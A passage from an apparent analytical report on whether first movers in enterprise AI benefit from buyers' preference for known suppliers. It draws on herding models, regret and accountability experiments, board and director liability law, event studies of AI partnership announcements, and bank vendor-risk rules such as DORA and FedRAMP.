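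The assumption that able managers make the same mistakes is less important than Scharfstein and Stein thought. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, show that managers can herd even without this assumption if they all initially lean towards one option. Buyers often lean towards a supplier whose name everyone knows.

In the model, the second manager copies whatever the first one did, so the model doesn't favour old suppliers. If the first insurers to buy had chosen a start-up, later buyers would have chosen it too, for fear of harming their own reputations. Bikhchandani and Sharma add that this kind of herding is fragile because it is based on so little evidence.

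Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, explains why managers may avoid an unusual project even when it is clearly better than the industry standard. In his model, managers know more about their own ability than employers do, and employers judge them against others in the industry. The model also assumes that a very poor result especially harms the manager, for instance by leading to dismissal. Employers can judge a manager more accurately on a standard project. If every insurer's AI assistant disappoints because the technology isn't ready, each executive can point to the others, but an executive whose unusual supplier disappoints has no similar results to point to.

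A simplified version shows who takes the risk. Suppose luck either adds 3 points to a project's result or subtracts 3, with equal probability. Everyone who chooses the standard project has the same luck, so the employer can subtract its effect and see each manager's ability exactly. The unusual project is better by half a point, but nobody else has chosen it, so the employer sees only the raw result. Managers whose score falls below −2 lose their jobs.

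| Manager's ability | Score on the standard project | Score on the unusual project |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (−2.5) | −2.5, loses the job | 1 or −5, keeps the job half the time |
| Average (0) | 0, keeps the job | 3.5 or −2.5, keeps the job half the time |
| Very strong (2) | 2, keeps the job | 5.5 or −0.5, keeps the job |

The average manager turns down the better project because it would replace a safe job with an even chance of dismissal. A very strong manager would keep the job despite bad luck, and a weak one would lose it anyway. Zwiebel finds the same pattern in the full model, where managers of very high and very low ability are more likely to adopt superior innovations than those in between. If this carries over to AI, a start-up's first large customers will tend to be companies whose executives are either unusually secure in their jobs or already at risk of losing them.

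Most of the evidence on these models comes from finance, and it is mixed. One study in Hirshleifer and Teoh's review *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (2003) comes close to the saying about IBM, finding that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over forecasts that departed from the consensus. Another study in the review found that analysts on average exaggerate their differences from one another, which is the opposite of herding. Neither result transfers easily to procurement, because employers can score an analyst's forecasts within months, while a software purchase may take years to judge.

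### Experiments on regret and responsibility

*The Influence of Anticipating Regret and Responsibility on Purchase Decisions* (Simonson, 1992) tested whether thinking about making a mistake makes people more likely to choose a known brand. In the first experiment, Simonson randomly assigned 218 students to four groups and asked them to choose between a well-known brand and a cheaper, lesser-known one in three product categories. One choice was between a $299 Panasonic video recorder and a $209 SounDesign recorder with the same listed features. The students had no information about reliability.

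| Group | Share of choices for the better-known brand |
|---|---|
| No special instructions | 50% |
| Expected to learn which brand was better | 58% |
| Also imagined how they would feel if they chose wrongly | 67% |
| Expected to learn which was better, and expected researchers to rate their decisions | 55% |

Only the group that imagined choosing wrongly differed significantly from the group without instructions. The group whose members expected other people to judge them is the most relevant to premise 2, but its five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

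In another experiment, Simonson asked 122 students to compare buying a cheap, lesser-known CD player that turned out to be less reliable with paying more for a well-known one that turned out to be no better. Of the students, 67% said they would feel more responsible in the first case. When they imagined that a friend had made the purchase for them, 82% said they would be more upset with the friend over the lesser-known brand. This is good support for premise 2, because most of the students blamed someone else more for making the unusual choice.

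However, in the group that expected a rating, 58% thought the researchers would consider it a bigger mistake to pay extra for a famous brand that was no better, though this majority was only borderline significant. Students who imagined choosing wrongly also tended to expect more regret over the famous brand, even though they expected to be more upset with themselves over the unknown one. Simonson concluded that regret and responsibility are separate feelings. Kim (2023) proposed in *The Effect of Anticipating Regret and Satisfaction on Consumer Preference* that anticipating regret moves people away from the default option. The evidence about blame is therefore more useful here than the evidence about regret.

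Students choosing imaginary video recorders differ greatly from executives choosing an AI supplier, but one difference probably makes the effect stronger in companies. The students imagined spending their own money, so they would have borne the cost of overpaying for a famous name. A manager who overpays spends the employer's money, and few people will notice if a cheaper product would have worked just as well.

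The rating group's answers suggest that people respond to what they think their judges value. This fits a 1999 review of research on accountability by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock. They concluded that having to answer for a decision makes people think more carefully only if they know in advance that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they can't guess and which cares more about how they decided than about the result. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to shift their position towards it. An executive whose superiors already trust Microsoft, know little about AI and will judge the purchase by its outcome therefore has strong reasons to conform.

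### How often managers choose defensively

In the largest survey of defensive choices among these studies, Artinger and colleagues asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Most managers (80%) reported at least one defensive decision, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

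The researchers consider these figures conservative, because people tend to under-report such behaviour and because managers who feared embarrassing results may not have passed the invitation to their subordinates. But respondents read in the question that defensive decisions are frequent, which may have made them more willing to admit to some. The 950 were also less than 5% of the organisation's roughly 20,000 managers. The survey is good evidence that defensive choices are common in that administration, but weaker evidence of how common they are elsewhere.

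The managers' own examples suggest that fear of blame is only part of the explanation. About 35% involved avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% giving in to pressure from superiors. An incumbent supplier can also benefit without anyone fearing dismissal. One manager kept an outside IT support firm despite very bad service, and admitted that the team should have made the effort to find another. Artinger and colleagues put this down to lack of motivation.

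How a team treats mistakes also seems to matter. Managers reported fewer defensive decisions in teams that dealt with failure constructively, for example by looking for ways to solve the problem better next time instead of for the person responsible. That survey can't establish cause and effect, but a later experiment can. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. Defensive decisions increased when team members couldn't safely admit mistakes and their leader also lacked authenticity. An authentic leader offset the effect of an unsafe team. The researchers' first estimate was that defensive decisions cost the organisation 10.8% of its annual revenue in missed opportunities, but this is only a rough guide because it comes from one organisation and a newly developed tool. The experiment shows that premise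 2 will hold more strongly in some companies than in others, and a start-up will find it easier to sell to those that forgive honest mistakes.

### Shared blame and the pressure to buy AI

Spreading the blame across a buying group is not enough to make its members prefer the start-up. In the worked example, if 14 people share both credit and blame equally, every score shrinks by the same factor and each of them still prefers the known supplier. If they share only the blame and the sponsor keeps all the credit, the sponsor's expected score for the start-up rises from −0.8 to 0.59, but the score for the known supplier also rises, to 0.79. With the blame shared, the sponsor would prefer the start-up only if a larger gain also earned the sponsor more credit.

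Groups can also lose information. Hirshleifer and Teoh describe a model by Khanna and Slezak in which managers make recommendations in turn, each after hearing the earlier ones. Later speakers start to follow earlier ones, and the group's decision gets worse. If the insurer's security officer speaks first and favours Microsoft, the claims handler who has found a better tool may keep quiet. Asking each member to report separately to a superior avoids this, but the superior then has to make sure they don't confer.

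Since 2023, managers have also had reason to fear blame for adopting AI too slowly. Defensive choices don't always reduce risk. Artinger and Gigerenzer's 2018 paper gives the example of investors before the 2008 financial crisis who bought an asset they thought was overvalued because everyone else was buying it. Gartner's 2026 finding that boards and chief executives often push for unplanned technology purchases suggests that managers face similar pressure today, though it doesn't show whether those boards punish delay more than a failed project. There is also pressure to move more slowly, since hard-to-verify claims delayed many of the buyers in Salivio's survey.

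Pressure to adopt AI helps start-ups mainly when no known supplier has a usable product. Suppose that waiting normally earns the manager in the worked example a score of 0. The manager then prefers the known supplier (0.6) to waiting, and waiting to the start-up (−0.8). If superiors begin to punish delay with a score of −1, the manager will prefer the start-up to waiting, but will still choose a known supplier if one has a usable product. A first mover therefore gains most from this pressure in the months before established firms release their own versions.

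## Justifying the purchase to executives, boards and shareholders

A manager who fears blame needs a reason for the purchase that superiors will accept, both when they approve it and if it later fails. Justifiability is how easily people can defend their choice of supplier to those who approve or judge it. The third premise of the argument for a first-mover advantage is partly about justifiability, since it assumes that approvers accept a known name as a reason to buy. A name that satisfies a chief executive may not satisfy directors, who have legal duties, or shareholders, who have money at stake.

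### Three things a board may want explained

When executives talk about making an AI purchase "explainable to the board", they can mean three things. Suppose a bank buys a tool to find clauses in loan agreements that would let a borrower delay repayment, and some months later the bank's lawyers discover that it missed one. A director might then ask for an explanation in any of the three senses.

| Director's question | What would answer it | Does a famous supplier help? |
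|---|---|---|
| Why did the model miss this clause? (model explainability) | An account of how the model reached that output | No |
| How does the supplier control errors and leaks? (risk control) | Test results, access rules, audits, a plan for incidents | Somewhat, since large suppliers tend to have the documents ready |
| Why did we choose this supplier? (justifiability) | A comparison with the alternatives | Yes, if the board accepts the name as a reason |

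If the supplier is Microsoft, the bank can justify its choice briefly by saying that Microsoft is financially solid, that the bank already has a contract with it, and that other banks use its software. But these reasons don't tell a director how the tool works. Nobody may be able to say why the model missed the clause, because even the developers of large language models can only partly explain individual outputs. The model will write an explanation if asked, but that explanation may not describe what actually produced the answer.

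A start-up could have the opposite problem. If its tool applies written rules and highlights the sentence that triggered each warning, the bank can explain every result, including that the tool missed the clause because it matched none of the rules. The directors may still want to know why the bank entrusts confidential contracts to a company they have never heard of.

The bank can accept less model explainability if the tool quotes the passage behind each warning, which a lawyer can check in seconds. The tool can't quote a clause it missed, so the bank also needs to test it on contracts that its lawyers have already read. If 200 of those contracts contain a clause the tool should flag, and it flags 194 of them, the board knows that it misses about 3%. The test works equally well for tools from famous and unknown suppliers.

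### What directors answer for in court

About two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law determines what many directors of large American companies are answerable for. The state's courts distinguish between a bad outcome and a poor decision-making process.

Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. The court won't consider whether their decision was wise unless the shareholder who sued overcomes that presumption, for instance by showing that the directors had a personal interest in the deal or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union had approved its sale after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive.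 The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, even though the price was well above the market price. Delaware then changed its statute so that companies could exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith, and most large companies have done so.

The duty of oversight comes from the *Caremark* case of 1996, which concerned a health-care company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referrals. The Delaware Supreme Court restated the duty ten years later, holding that directors breach it if they make no attempt to set up a system for reporting important risks to them, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders rarely win such cases, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) survived a motion to dismiss. It was brought against the directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board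 had no committee or regular procedure for monitoring food safety.

Shareholders have so far found it harder to hold directors liable under this duty for software failures. They sued the directors of the software company SolarWinds after attackers hid malicious code in its products and spread it to thousands of customers. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022 because weak oversight of a business risk does not by itself amount to bad faith. The bank's directors would probably face a greater risk of liability if they received no reports on whether the tool was causing breaches of lending law. Choosing a famous supplier wouldn't protect them from that claim. Since a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, executives also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas, so the bank's CIO has a similar reason to want regular reports.

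A statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on advice. It covers reports from the company's own staff, and from outside experts if the directors reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. A consultant who compares document-review tools for the bank could qualify. Even a famous supplier's sales team probably wouldn't, because it profits if the bank buys. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a dispute over an executive's pay at Disney, the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways to defeat the protection, such as showing that the directors didn't rely on the expert.

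So in law, a documented process protects a board better than a supplier's famous name does. Suppose one bank's board approves a Microsoft tool in five minutes without any papers, while another's approves a start-up's tool after reading an outside specialist's comparison of four products. If both tools fail, the second board has the stronger defence. Shareholders can often inspect minutes and board papers before they sue, and the first board would have few records to show them.

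The difference matters less in practice, because the first board will probably pay nothing either, given the exemption for carelessness, and many AI purchases never reach the board. A known supplier also makes the process easier to document, since a consultant can quickly find its accounts and large customers who will vouch for it. A director who fears embarrassment more than a lawsuit may still find a familiar name more reassuring than thorough documentation.

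### What boards and companies disclose about AI

Boards have begun to create the kind of record courts look for. The accounting firm EY reviewed the filings of Fortune 100 companies in 2025 and found that 48% named AI risk as part of the board's oversight, up from 16% a year earlier. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk that year, up from 12% in 2023. The most common concern, at 38%, was reputational damage.

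These figures measure what companies write, and their actual oversight may have changed much less. Adding a paragraph on AI to a filing takes little work, and lawyers have good reason to recommend one. The same problem affects research that uses filings to measure AI use. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scores 510 firms from 1 to 5 on the text of their annual reports from 2016 to 2025. On such a scale, a company that describes its AI projects at length may score higher than one that uses AI heavily but writes little about it.

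Some evidence suggests that investors care about risk control. In *Does AI bring value to firms?*, Tawei Wang and Ju-Chun Yen studied the AI projects and AI risks that American companies disclose in their annual filings. Both were "value relevant", meaning statistically related to how investors valued the company. Wang and Yen conclude that investors value a firm's awareness of AI risks. However, well-run companies may simply disclose more and also be worth more, so the disclosures may not have raised their value. If investors do respond to these disclosures, a company can benefit from making them without using a well-known supplier.

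### When people choose what they can defend

The need for a reason can change which option people pick. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky argued in *Reason-based choice* (1993) that people facing a hard choice look for reasons that would justify it to themselves and others. In one experiment they discuss, people imagined passing a shop with a one-day sale on CD players. They could buy one or wait until they knew more.

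| Players on offer | Chose the Sony | Chose the Aiwa | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Sony at a bargain price of $99 | 66% | – | 34% |
| The same Sony, and a better Aiwa at a bargain price of $169 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| The same Sony, and an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

When both offers were good, people had a reason to buy each player but no clear reason to prefer one, and more of them put off the decision. Fewer put it off when the alternative was the inferior Aiwa, because it gave them an easy argument for the Sony.

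A bank with two good document-review tools on its shortlist is in the same position as the people in the second row. Many buyers in Salivio's survey also took longer to decide when they couldn't verify suppliers' claims. A famous name can settle such a choice because everyone on the committee recognises it as a reason, even if they disagree about how much accuracy is worth. This supports premise 3 well, but only when the options are otherwise close.

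People search harder for such reasons when they have to answer to others. Simonson's *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989) studied the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option that clearly beats it. The effect was stronger among people who expected others to evaluate them. They also thought that choosing the clearly better option was easier to justify and less likely to draw criticism. Simonson notes that the effect violates a minimum condition of most theories of choice, that adding an option can't make an existing one more popular.

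A few invented figures show how this could work for the bank.

| Tool | Share of clauses found | Yearly price |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 97% | $90,000 |
| Known supplier | 93% | $60,000 |
| Possible third bid, version A | 95% | $100,000 |
| Possible third bid, version B | 91% | $70,000 |

Version A costs more and finds fewer clauses than the start-up's tool, but finds more clauses than the known supplier's, so adding it to the shortlist should help the start-up. Version B costs more and finds fewer clauses than the known supplier's tool, but is cheaper than the start-up's, so it should help the known supplier. Neither bid changes the price or performance of the two serious candidates. In a company that requires three quotes, whoever picks the third bidder can make either candidate easier to defend. How easily a purchase can be justified therefore depends partly on which bids approvers compare,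 and a sponsor who knows this can use the third bid to help an unknown supplier.

### Whether companies copied Kodak

Buyers can also justify a purchase by pointing to a respected company that has already made it. In 1989, the photography company Eastman Kodak handed its data centres over to IBM, at a time when large companies seldom let outsiders run so much of their computing. *Diffusion of information technology outsourcing* (Loh and Venkatraman, 1992) examined whether other companies had copied the decision.

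They inferred this from how fast outsourcing spread. Let m be the number of companies that might outsource and N the number that already have. The two simplest models differ in what persuades the remaining companies to outsource.

- With external influence, such as advertising and press coverage, the number of new adopters each year is p × (m − N).
- With internal influence, which means imitation, it is q × N × (m − N).

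If 100 companies might outsource and p is 0.1, external influence leads 10 to do so in the first year, 9 in the second and about 8 in the third. Imitation starts slowly and speeds up. If two companies have already outsourced and q is 0.01, about 2, 4 and 7 more follow in the first three years. Loh and Venkatraman found that imitation explained the spread of outsourcing better than external influence did, and that imitation was stronger after Kodak's announcement, which they called the Kodak effect.

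Loh and Venkatraman's finding of a Kodak effect did not hold up well. *Diffusion of Information Systems Outsourcing* (Hu, Saunders and Gebelt, 1997) repeated the test on 175 firms that outsourced between January 1985 and January 1995. It compared models of internal influence, external influence and two mixtures of them. A mixed model fitted best, and there was no evidence of a Kodak effect. This result deserves more weight because it covers more than five years after Kodak's decision, whereas Loh and Venkatraman wrote only three years after it.

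Neither study could establish why companies outsourced. A recession or a fall in suppliers' prices could have sped up adoption without any imitation, and a company that did imitate Kodak might have believed that Kodak had researched the question well. The curves also count companies that outsourced whichever supplier they chose, so even a real Kodak effect would have been evidence only that a prominent customer makes a practice easier to defend. Kodak had chosen IBM, which was famous in 1989 but a latecomer to outsourcing. Electronic Data Systems had been running other companies' computers since the 1960s.

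### What executives gain from fashionable technology

Executives can also benefit when people associate their company with a fashionable technology, whether or not the technology works. Ping Wang (2010) followed 109 large companies for a decade, comparing their IT budgets and press coverage. Companies that the press linked to fashionable technologies did not perform better, but they had better reputations and paid their executives more in the near term. Companies that invested in the technologies had the same benefits, but their performance was worse at first and improved later.

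MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* reports that when a company's links to a fashionable technology rose by 1%, its reputation score in the annual list of America's Most Admired Companies was 0.52% higher the following year, even if it hadn't invested in the technology. A company with a score of 6.00 would move to about 6.03. Among companies that did invest, each $1 million was associated with a gain of 0.66 points on a scale from 1 to 10. That rate can't hold for large investments, since $10 million would take an average company past the top of the scale. Measuring reputation a year later partly guards against reverse causation, but a company whose reputation is already rising may also attract more press coverage.

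These results fit an older study of management fashions. *What Bandwagons Bring* (Staw and Epstein, 2000) found that companies associated with popular techniques such as total quality management were more admired and paid their chief executives more, but did not perform better. Together the two studies are fairly good evidence that outsiders reward companies for appearing up to date. However, both concern techniques and technologies, not suppliers, and a company can appear up to date with any supplier. A famous AI partner may help mainly by getting the company into the news.

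A business relationship that starts because of a fashion can also outlast that fashion. *Asymmetric Effects of Fashions on the Formation and Dissolution of Networks* (Yue, 2011) studied directors who sat on the boards of both an Internet company and a firm in the S&P 1500 share index between 1996 and 2006. Fashion strongly affected whether firms formed these ties but not whether they ended them, because by then the firms had direct experience of their partners. If AI contracts follow this pattern, a company that chose a supplier in 2023 to impress its board may keep that supplier for other reasons.

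### Whether shareholders reward a named AI partner

In late 2025, a deal with OpenAI often raised a company's share price. Etsy rose 7.3% and Shopify 4.5% on news that shoppers could buy through them inside ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *Etsy, Shopify gain on ChatGPT instant checkout partnership* (2025). Walmart gained 5% when it made a similar deal in October, as DealStreetAsia's *Walmart, OpenAI tie up to offer shopping feature on ChatGPT* reported. PayPal's shares jumped 9.3% in early trading after it agreed to put its digital wallet into ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *PayPal Reaches Deal to Put Digital Wallet Into OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2025). Sometimes shares rose after only a mention. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Golden Touch Spreads as Stocks Soar* (2025) reports that Figma climbed 7.4% and the marketing software company HubSpot 2.6% after presenters named them at an OpenAI event.

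Most of these deals have little to do with enterprise procurement. The retailers gained a new place to sell and PayPal gained a new source of payments, so investors may have been valuing access to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Some of the largest gains went to companies that sell to OpenAI. Oracle's shares jumped 36% after it forecast strong cloud sales, including a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, according to Reinicke's *Dot-com fears rise with tech stocks seeing $100 billion swings* (2025). A chip deal with OpenAI briefly added about $100 billion to AMD's value. *OpenAI delivers Midas touch to AMD as AI economy booms* (Axios, 2025) interpreted the deal as a signal to investors that AMD was keeping pace in AI. An endorsement from an established company can also raise a share price. Shares in the AI chip company Cerebras rose about 26% on a partnership with its much larger rival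 Nvidia, according to *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (Reuters, 2026).

The closest case to an ordinary software purchase came in February 2026, when Anthropic announced that it was developing tools for banking, wealth management and personnel work with several partners. Reuters (2026) reported that the partners' shares rose between 0.4% and 5.3%. But an index of American software companies rose 1.4% the same day, so the partner with the smallest gain did worse than the index.

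Researchers make this kind of correction with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market and subtract that from its actual return:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return),

where a and b come from the share's earlier trading. If a is 0 and b is 1, the Anthropic partners' abnormal returns ranged from −1.0% to 3.9%. The correction may be too harsh here, because relief at Anthropic's announcement also helped to lift the index.

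A one-day rise in share price shows that investors thought the news made the company more valuable, but they may be wrong. Five months after Walmart's deal, Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that the conversion rate was three times lower for purchases completed inside ChatGPT than for those that sent the shopper to Walmart's website. OpenAI had by then stopped prioritising the checkout feature, saying it wasn't flexible enough, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026). Oracle's shares lost their entire OpenAI-related gain within three months, as Sherwood News' *Oracle's earnings unlikely to get the giddy reaction they did last time* noted.

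A single share-price rise also can't show how investors would have reacted to the same deal with another supplier. Their preferences can change quickly. By December 2025, Fortune (2025) contrasted doubts about OpenAI's ability to pay its partners with the success of companies that supply Google's owner, Alphabet. Broadcom, which builds Google's AI chips, had gained 68% in the year. Being the first mover in general-purpose chatbots had not kept investors confident in OpenAI's deals.

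News reports are a biased sample as well, because journalists write about shares that jump and ignore deals that leave the price unchanged. Event studies that try to include every announcement show much smaller effects. *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026) examined 526 AI announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.176%, which would cost a company worth €20 billion about €35 million. The effect was less negative when the announcement involved an AI specialist or named a specific technology. This is the most direct evidence on whether a partner helps, and it gives the idea some support. But it does not show that investors reward these partnerships, and an AI specialist is not necessarily a famous company.

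*The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns* (Kurter and Bhatti, 2025) covered 138 announcements by 53 of Britain's largest listed companies and found no statistically significant effect on the day, when the average gain was 0.114%. If these shares' abnormal returns typically vary by about 1.5% a day, a sample of this size can't reliably detect an average effect smaller than about 0.25%. Investors didn't reward early adopters of AI, whose returns were significantly negative. *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?* (Terada) found that even the release of ChatGPT had no statistically significant effect on the shares of five big American technology companies, including OpenAI's partner Microsoft.

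Some share price gains may have little to do with the company's decisions. Mirova's *AI cybersecurity and digital ethics* summarises a study of companies that mentioned ChatGPT in their filings. Few of the effects were significant, but technology companies had positive abnormal returns whether they described ChatGPT as an opportunity or as a threat. Investors were probably reacting more to the subject of AI than to the choice of supplier. Even that reaction is hard to find over longer periods. Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different* reports that researchers tested several public signs of AI adoption, and none predicted a company's risk-adjusted share returns over the following four months.

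## Formal vendor checks and how they favour known suppliers

Even after a board has agreed to buy an AI tool, the staff who manage supplier risk can stop the purchase. Premise 3 of the argument for a first-mover advantage is that these reviewers, as well as senior people, accept a known name or a track record as a reason to buy. Officially, reviewers have to collect evidence about security, finances and contract terms and can't accept a name alone, but older or larger suppliers usually have more of this evidence ready.

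### The steps of a review

The bank that wants a tool to find clauses in loan agreements would check about six things before signing.

| Step | Risk it addresses | Does age help? | Does size help? | Does an existing contract help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire and audit reports | Leaks and break-ins | For the first year or so | Yes, audits cost money | Yes, if earlier reviews cover the new product |
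| Data terms | The supplier reuses or exposes confidential files | No | Little | Yes |
| Financial health | The supplier closes | Yes, through past accounts | Usually | Little |
| Customer references | The product fails in real use | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the bank's experience may be of another product |
| Liability and copyright indemnity | Losses the bank can't recover | No | Yes, large firms can pay | A little |
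| Exit plan | The service ends or gets worse | Little | Mixed | It can count against the supplier |

The security review usually starts with a long questionnaire about topics such as encryption, staff access and past breaches, and the supplier supports its answers with audit reports. The usual kind in the United States is a SOC 2 report, for which an independent accounting firm examines the supplier's security controls. A Type 1 report covers their design, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. A company founded last month can't have a Type 2 report, but one founded two years ago can, and being older than that adds little. ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, was published only in December 2023, so no supplier has held certification for much longer than its rivals. Neither a SOC 2 report nor ISO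 42001 certification measures how many clauses the bank's tool would miss.

New suppliers also struggle because they don't know what banks have to ask. This finding comes from a private discussion among banks, technology companies and regulators, reported in *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (Consumer Bankers Association and three other trade groups, 2026). The trade groups also found that dominant cloud and AI suppliers understand the questions but can withhold information or refuse audits because banks have few alternatives. The groups have a reason to stress these gaps, because they want regulators to stop criticising banks for them. But regulators have also complained that core providers, the firms that run banks' basic account systems, sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence, according to *Regulators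 propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026). A bank may therefore have less evidence about a dominant supplier than about a start-up and still approve the dominant supplier sooner.

The data terms settle whether the supplier may train models on the bank's loan agreements, how long it keeps them, and which subcontractors can see them. A start-up can offer the same promises as Microsoft, or stricter ones, but the bank's lawyers have already agreed to most of an incumbent supplier's wording. If the incumbent's product runs on another company's model, as with Claude on Microsoft's platform, the lawyers may still have to review that company. An incumbent may also have already settled who can see which files. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026), a conceptual paper, cites evidence that most corporate connections to generative AI lack single sign-on, the system companies use to control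 access to their other software.

The bank assesses financial health from the supplier's audited accounts and how long its cash will last. A start-up with 18 months of cash is a poor match for a three-year contract unless it can raise more. Providing references is even harder for a company with few customers. An incumbent may be able to rely on the bank's own experience with it, but good email software is weak evidence of how well its AI reads contracts.

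Copyright indemnities became common in late 2023. In September, Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued over the output of its Copilot products, and Google and OpenAI made similar promises that autumn. These promises have conditions, such as Microsoft's requirement that customers use the built-in content filters. A start-up can sign the same promise, but it is worth only what the start-up can pay. If a court awards $5 million against the bank, and the start-up has $1 million in cash and $2 million in insurance cover, the bank could have to pay the other $2 million itself. Contracts also commonly cap most other liability, often at a year's fees. If the tool costs $100,000 a year, the bank might recover only that much for a leak that cost it millions, whichever supplier it chose. Very large losses may exceed even a frontier lab's resources. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned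 investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The exit plan sets out how the bank would carry on without the supplier. A large supplier is less likely to close, which makes the plan less urgent. But if the bank's email, files and document review all depend on Microsoft, one failure could stop all three. An existing contract can therefore count against a supplier at this step, even before the bank considers the technical work of moving.

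### What US bank regulators ask for

The main US rules on how banks vet suppliers are in the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued in 2023. It lists a supplier's "previous experience in performing the activity" among the factors that banks typically consider, which is about as close as the guidance comes to requiring a track record. In early 2023, OpenAI had more experience of selling general-purpose chatbots than companies that had sold office software for decades, so a strict reading of this factor would have favoured OpenAI over the firms that most buyers would call established. By 2026, several suppliers had years of experience, so the factor distinguished much less between them.

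The regulators also warned banks against relying solely on what they already know about a supplier, because due diligence should fit the specific activity. When an existing supplier adds AI to its software, the bank should therefore do a new review that covers the AI. If a supplier lacks a long operating history, the bank can look for other evidence, monitor the supplier more closely or choose another one, which is the easiest option for a cautious reviewer.

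In September 2026 the regulators proposed replacing the guidance and acknowledged that people had read the 2023 text as discouraging arrangements with newer suppliers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Under the proposal, a bank could decide that a supplier's other strengths make up for its short history, and examiners would give weight to the bank's reasonable judgement. The proposal also drops several detailed lists of what banks should consider. It was not yet in force in early December 2026, because the regulators had extended the comment deadline to 16 December, as Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reported.

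Shorter guidance could help large AI suppliers as well as new ones. Banks told the trade groups that they use the detailed 2023 text as leverage, by pointing reluctant suppliers to the passage that covers a request. Banks had recently seen a similar change in the rules on model risk, which cover how they test the models they use. In April 2026 the OCC, which supervises national banks, issued new model-risk guidance that covers suppliers' products but leaves out generative AI. If the final text on suppliers is equally vague, a start-up may find it easier to get approved, but a bank may find it harder to get test results from a frontier lab.

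### Europe's rules for financial firms

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) mentions reputation more directly and, unlike American guidance, is legally binding. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024), which sets out the detailed rules, requires a firm to assess, before signing a contract, whether a technology supplier has the "business reputation", expertise and resources to support a critical or important function.

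The regulation sets no minimum age for suppliers, and firms can use independent audits and certificates as evidence. Firms must also consider whether they depend on one supplier or a small group, and how easily they could move a service elsewhere. Alexander (2026), in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*, reported that risk officers and regulators saw such concentration as a barrier to resilience. A bank that already runs most of its systems on Microsoft's cloud may therefore have a regulatory reason to buy its AI from someone else.

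In November 2025 European supervisors named 19 technology suppliers, including the largest cloud companies, as critical to the financial sector, which put them under direct oversight. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, noted that the regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that officials meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 expected specialist AI developers to come under direct supervision too. This would burden the labs, but it might also help them sell, because financial firms have to consider whether a supplier is under such oversight. A small start-up is unlikely to be important enough to qualify.

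The rules address a real problem. The first annual review of technology incidents under DORA found that third parties caused a third of ICT failures (Walker, 2026). But that figure covers all outside suppliers, so it is no evidence that new ones fail more often than old ones.

### Past performance and FedRAMP

The US government has scored its contractors' records since a reform in 1994. Agencies enter each contractor's performance in a shared database and consult it when they award new contracts. Senators later worried that this shut out new firms, so the Government Accountability Office studied dozens of purchases in 2011. It found only one in which bidders lacked relevant past performance. *Past performance and entry in procurement* (Butler, Carbone and colleagues, 2020) treats this finding as some support for the senators' concern, since firms without a record may not bid. The finding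 could also mean that most new bidders had relevant experience from elsewhere.

If a bidder has no record, a federal statute bars the agency from rating it favourably or unfavourably on past performance. This gives newcomers some protection, but a rival with an excellent record still wins if the bids are otherwise equal. The government began a broad rewrite of its purchasing regulations in 2025, but new regulations can't repeal the statute.

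Cloud services go through a separate programme called FedRAMP, which checks their security before federal agencies use them. A supplier traditionally needed an agency to sponsor its application, and the process often took a year or more. This favoured incumbents, because an agency had little reason to sponsor a company it had never worked with. In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a redesign called 20x, based on automated evidence, and the first pilot required no sponsor. That August FedRAMP began prioritising AI chatbots for federal workers, and it planned to open the new route more widely during 2026. The redesign removes much of the advantage of an existing relationship with an agency, although a small company still has to pay for the security work.

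### The cost of reviewing a small contract

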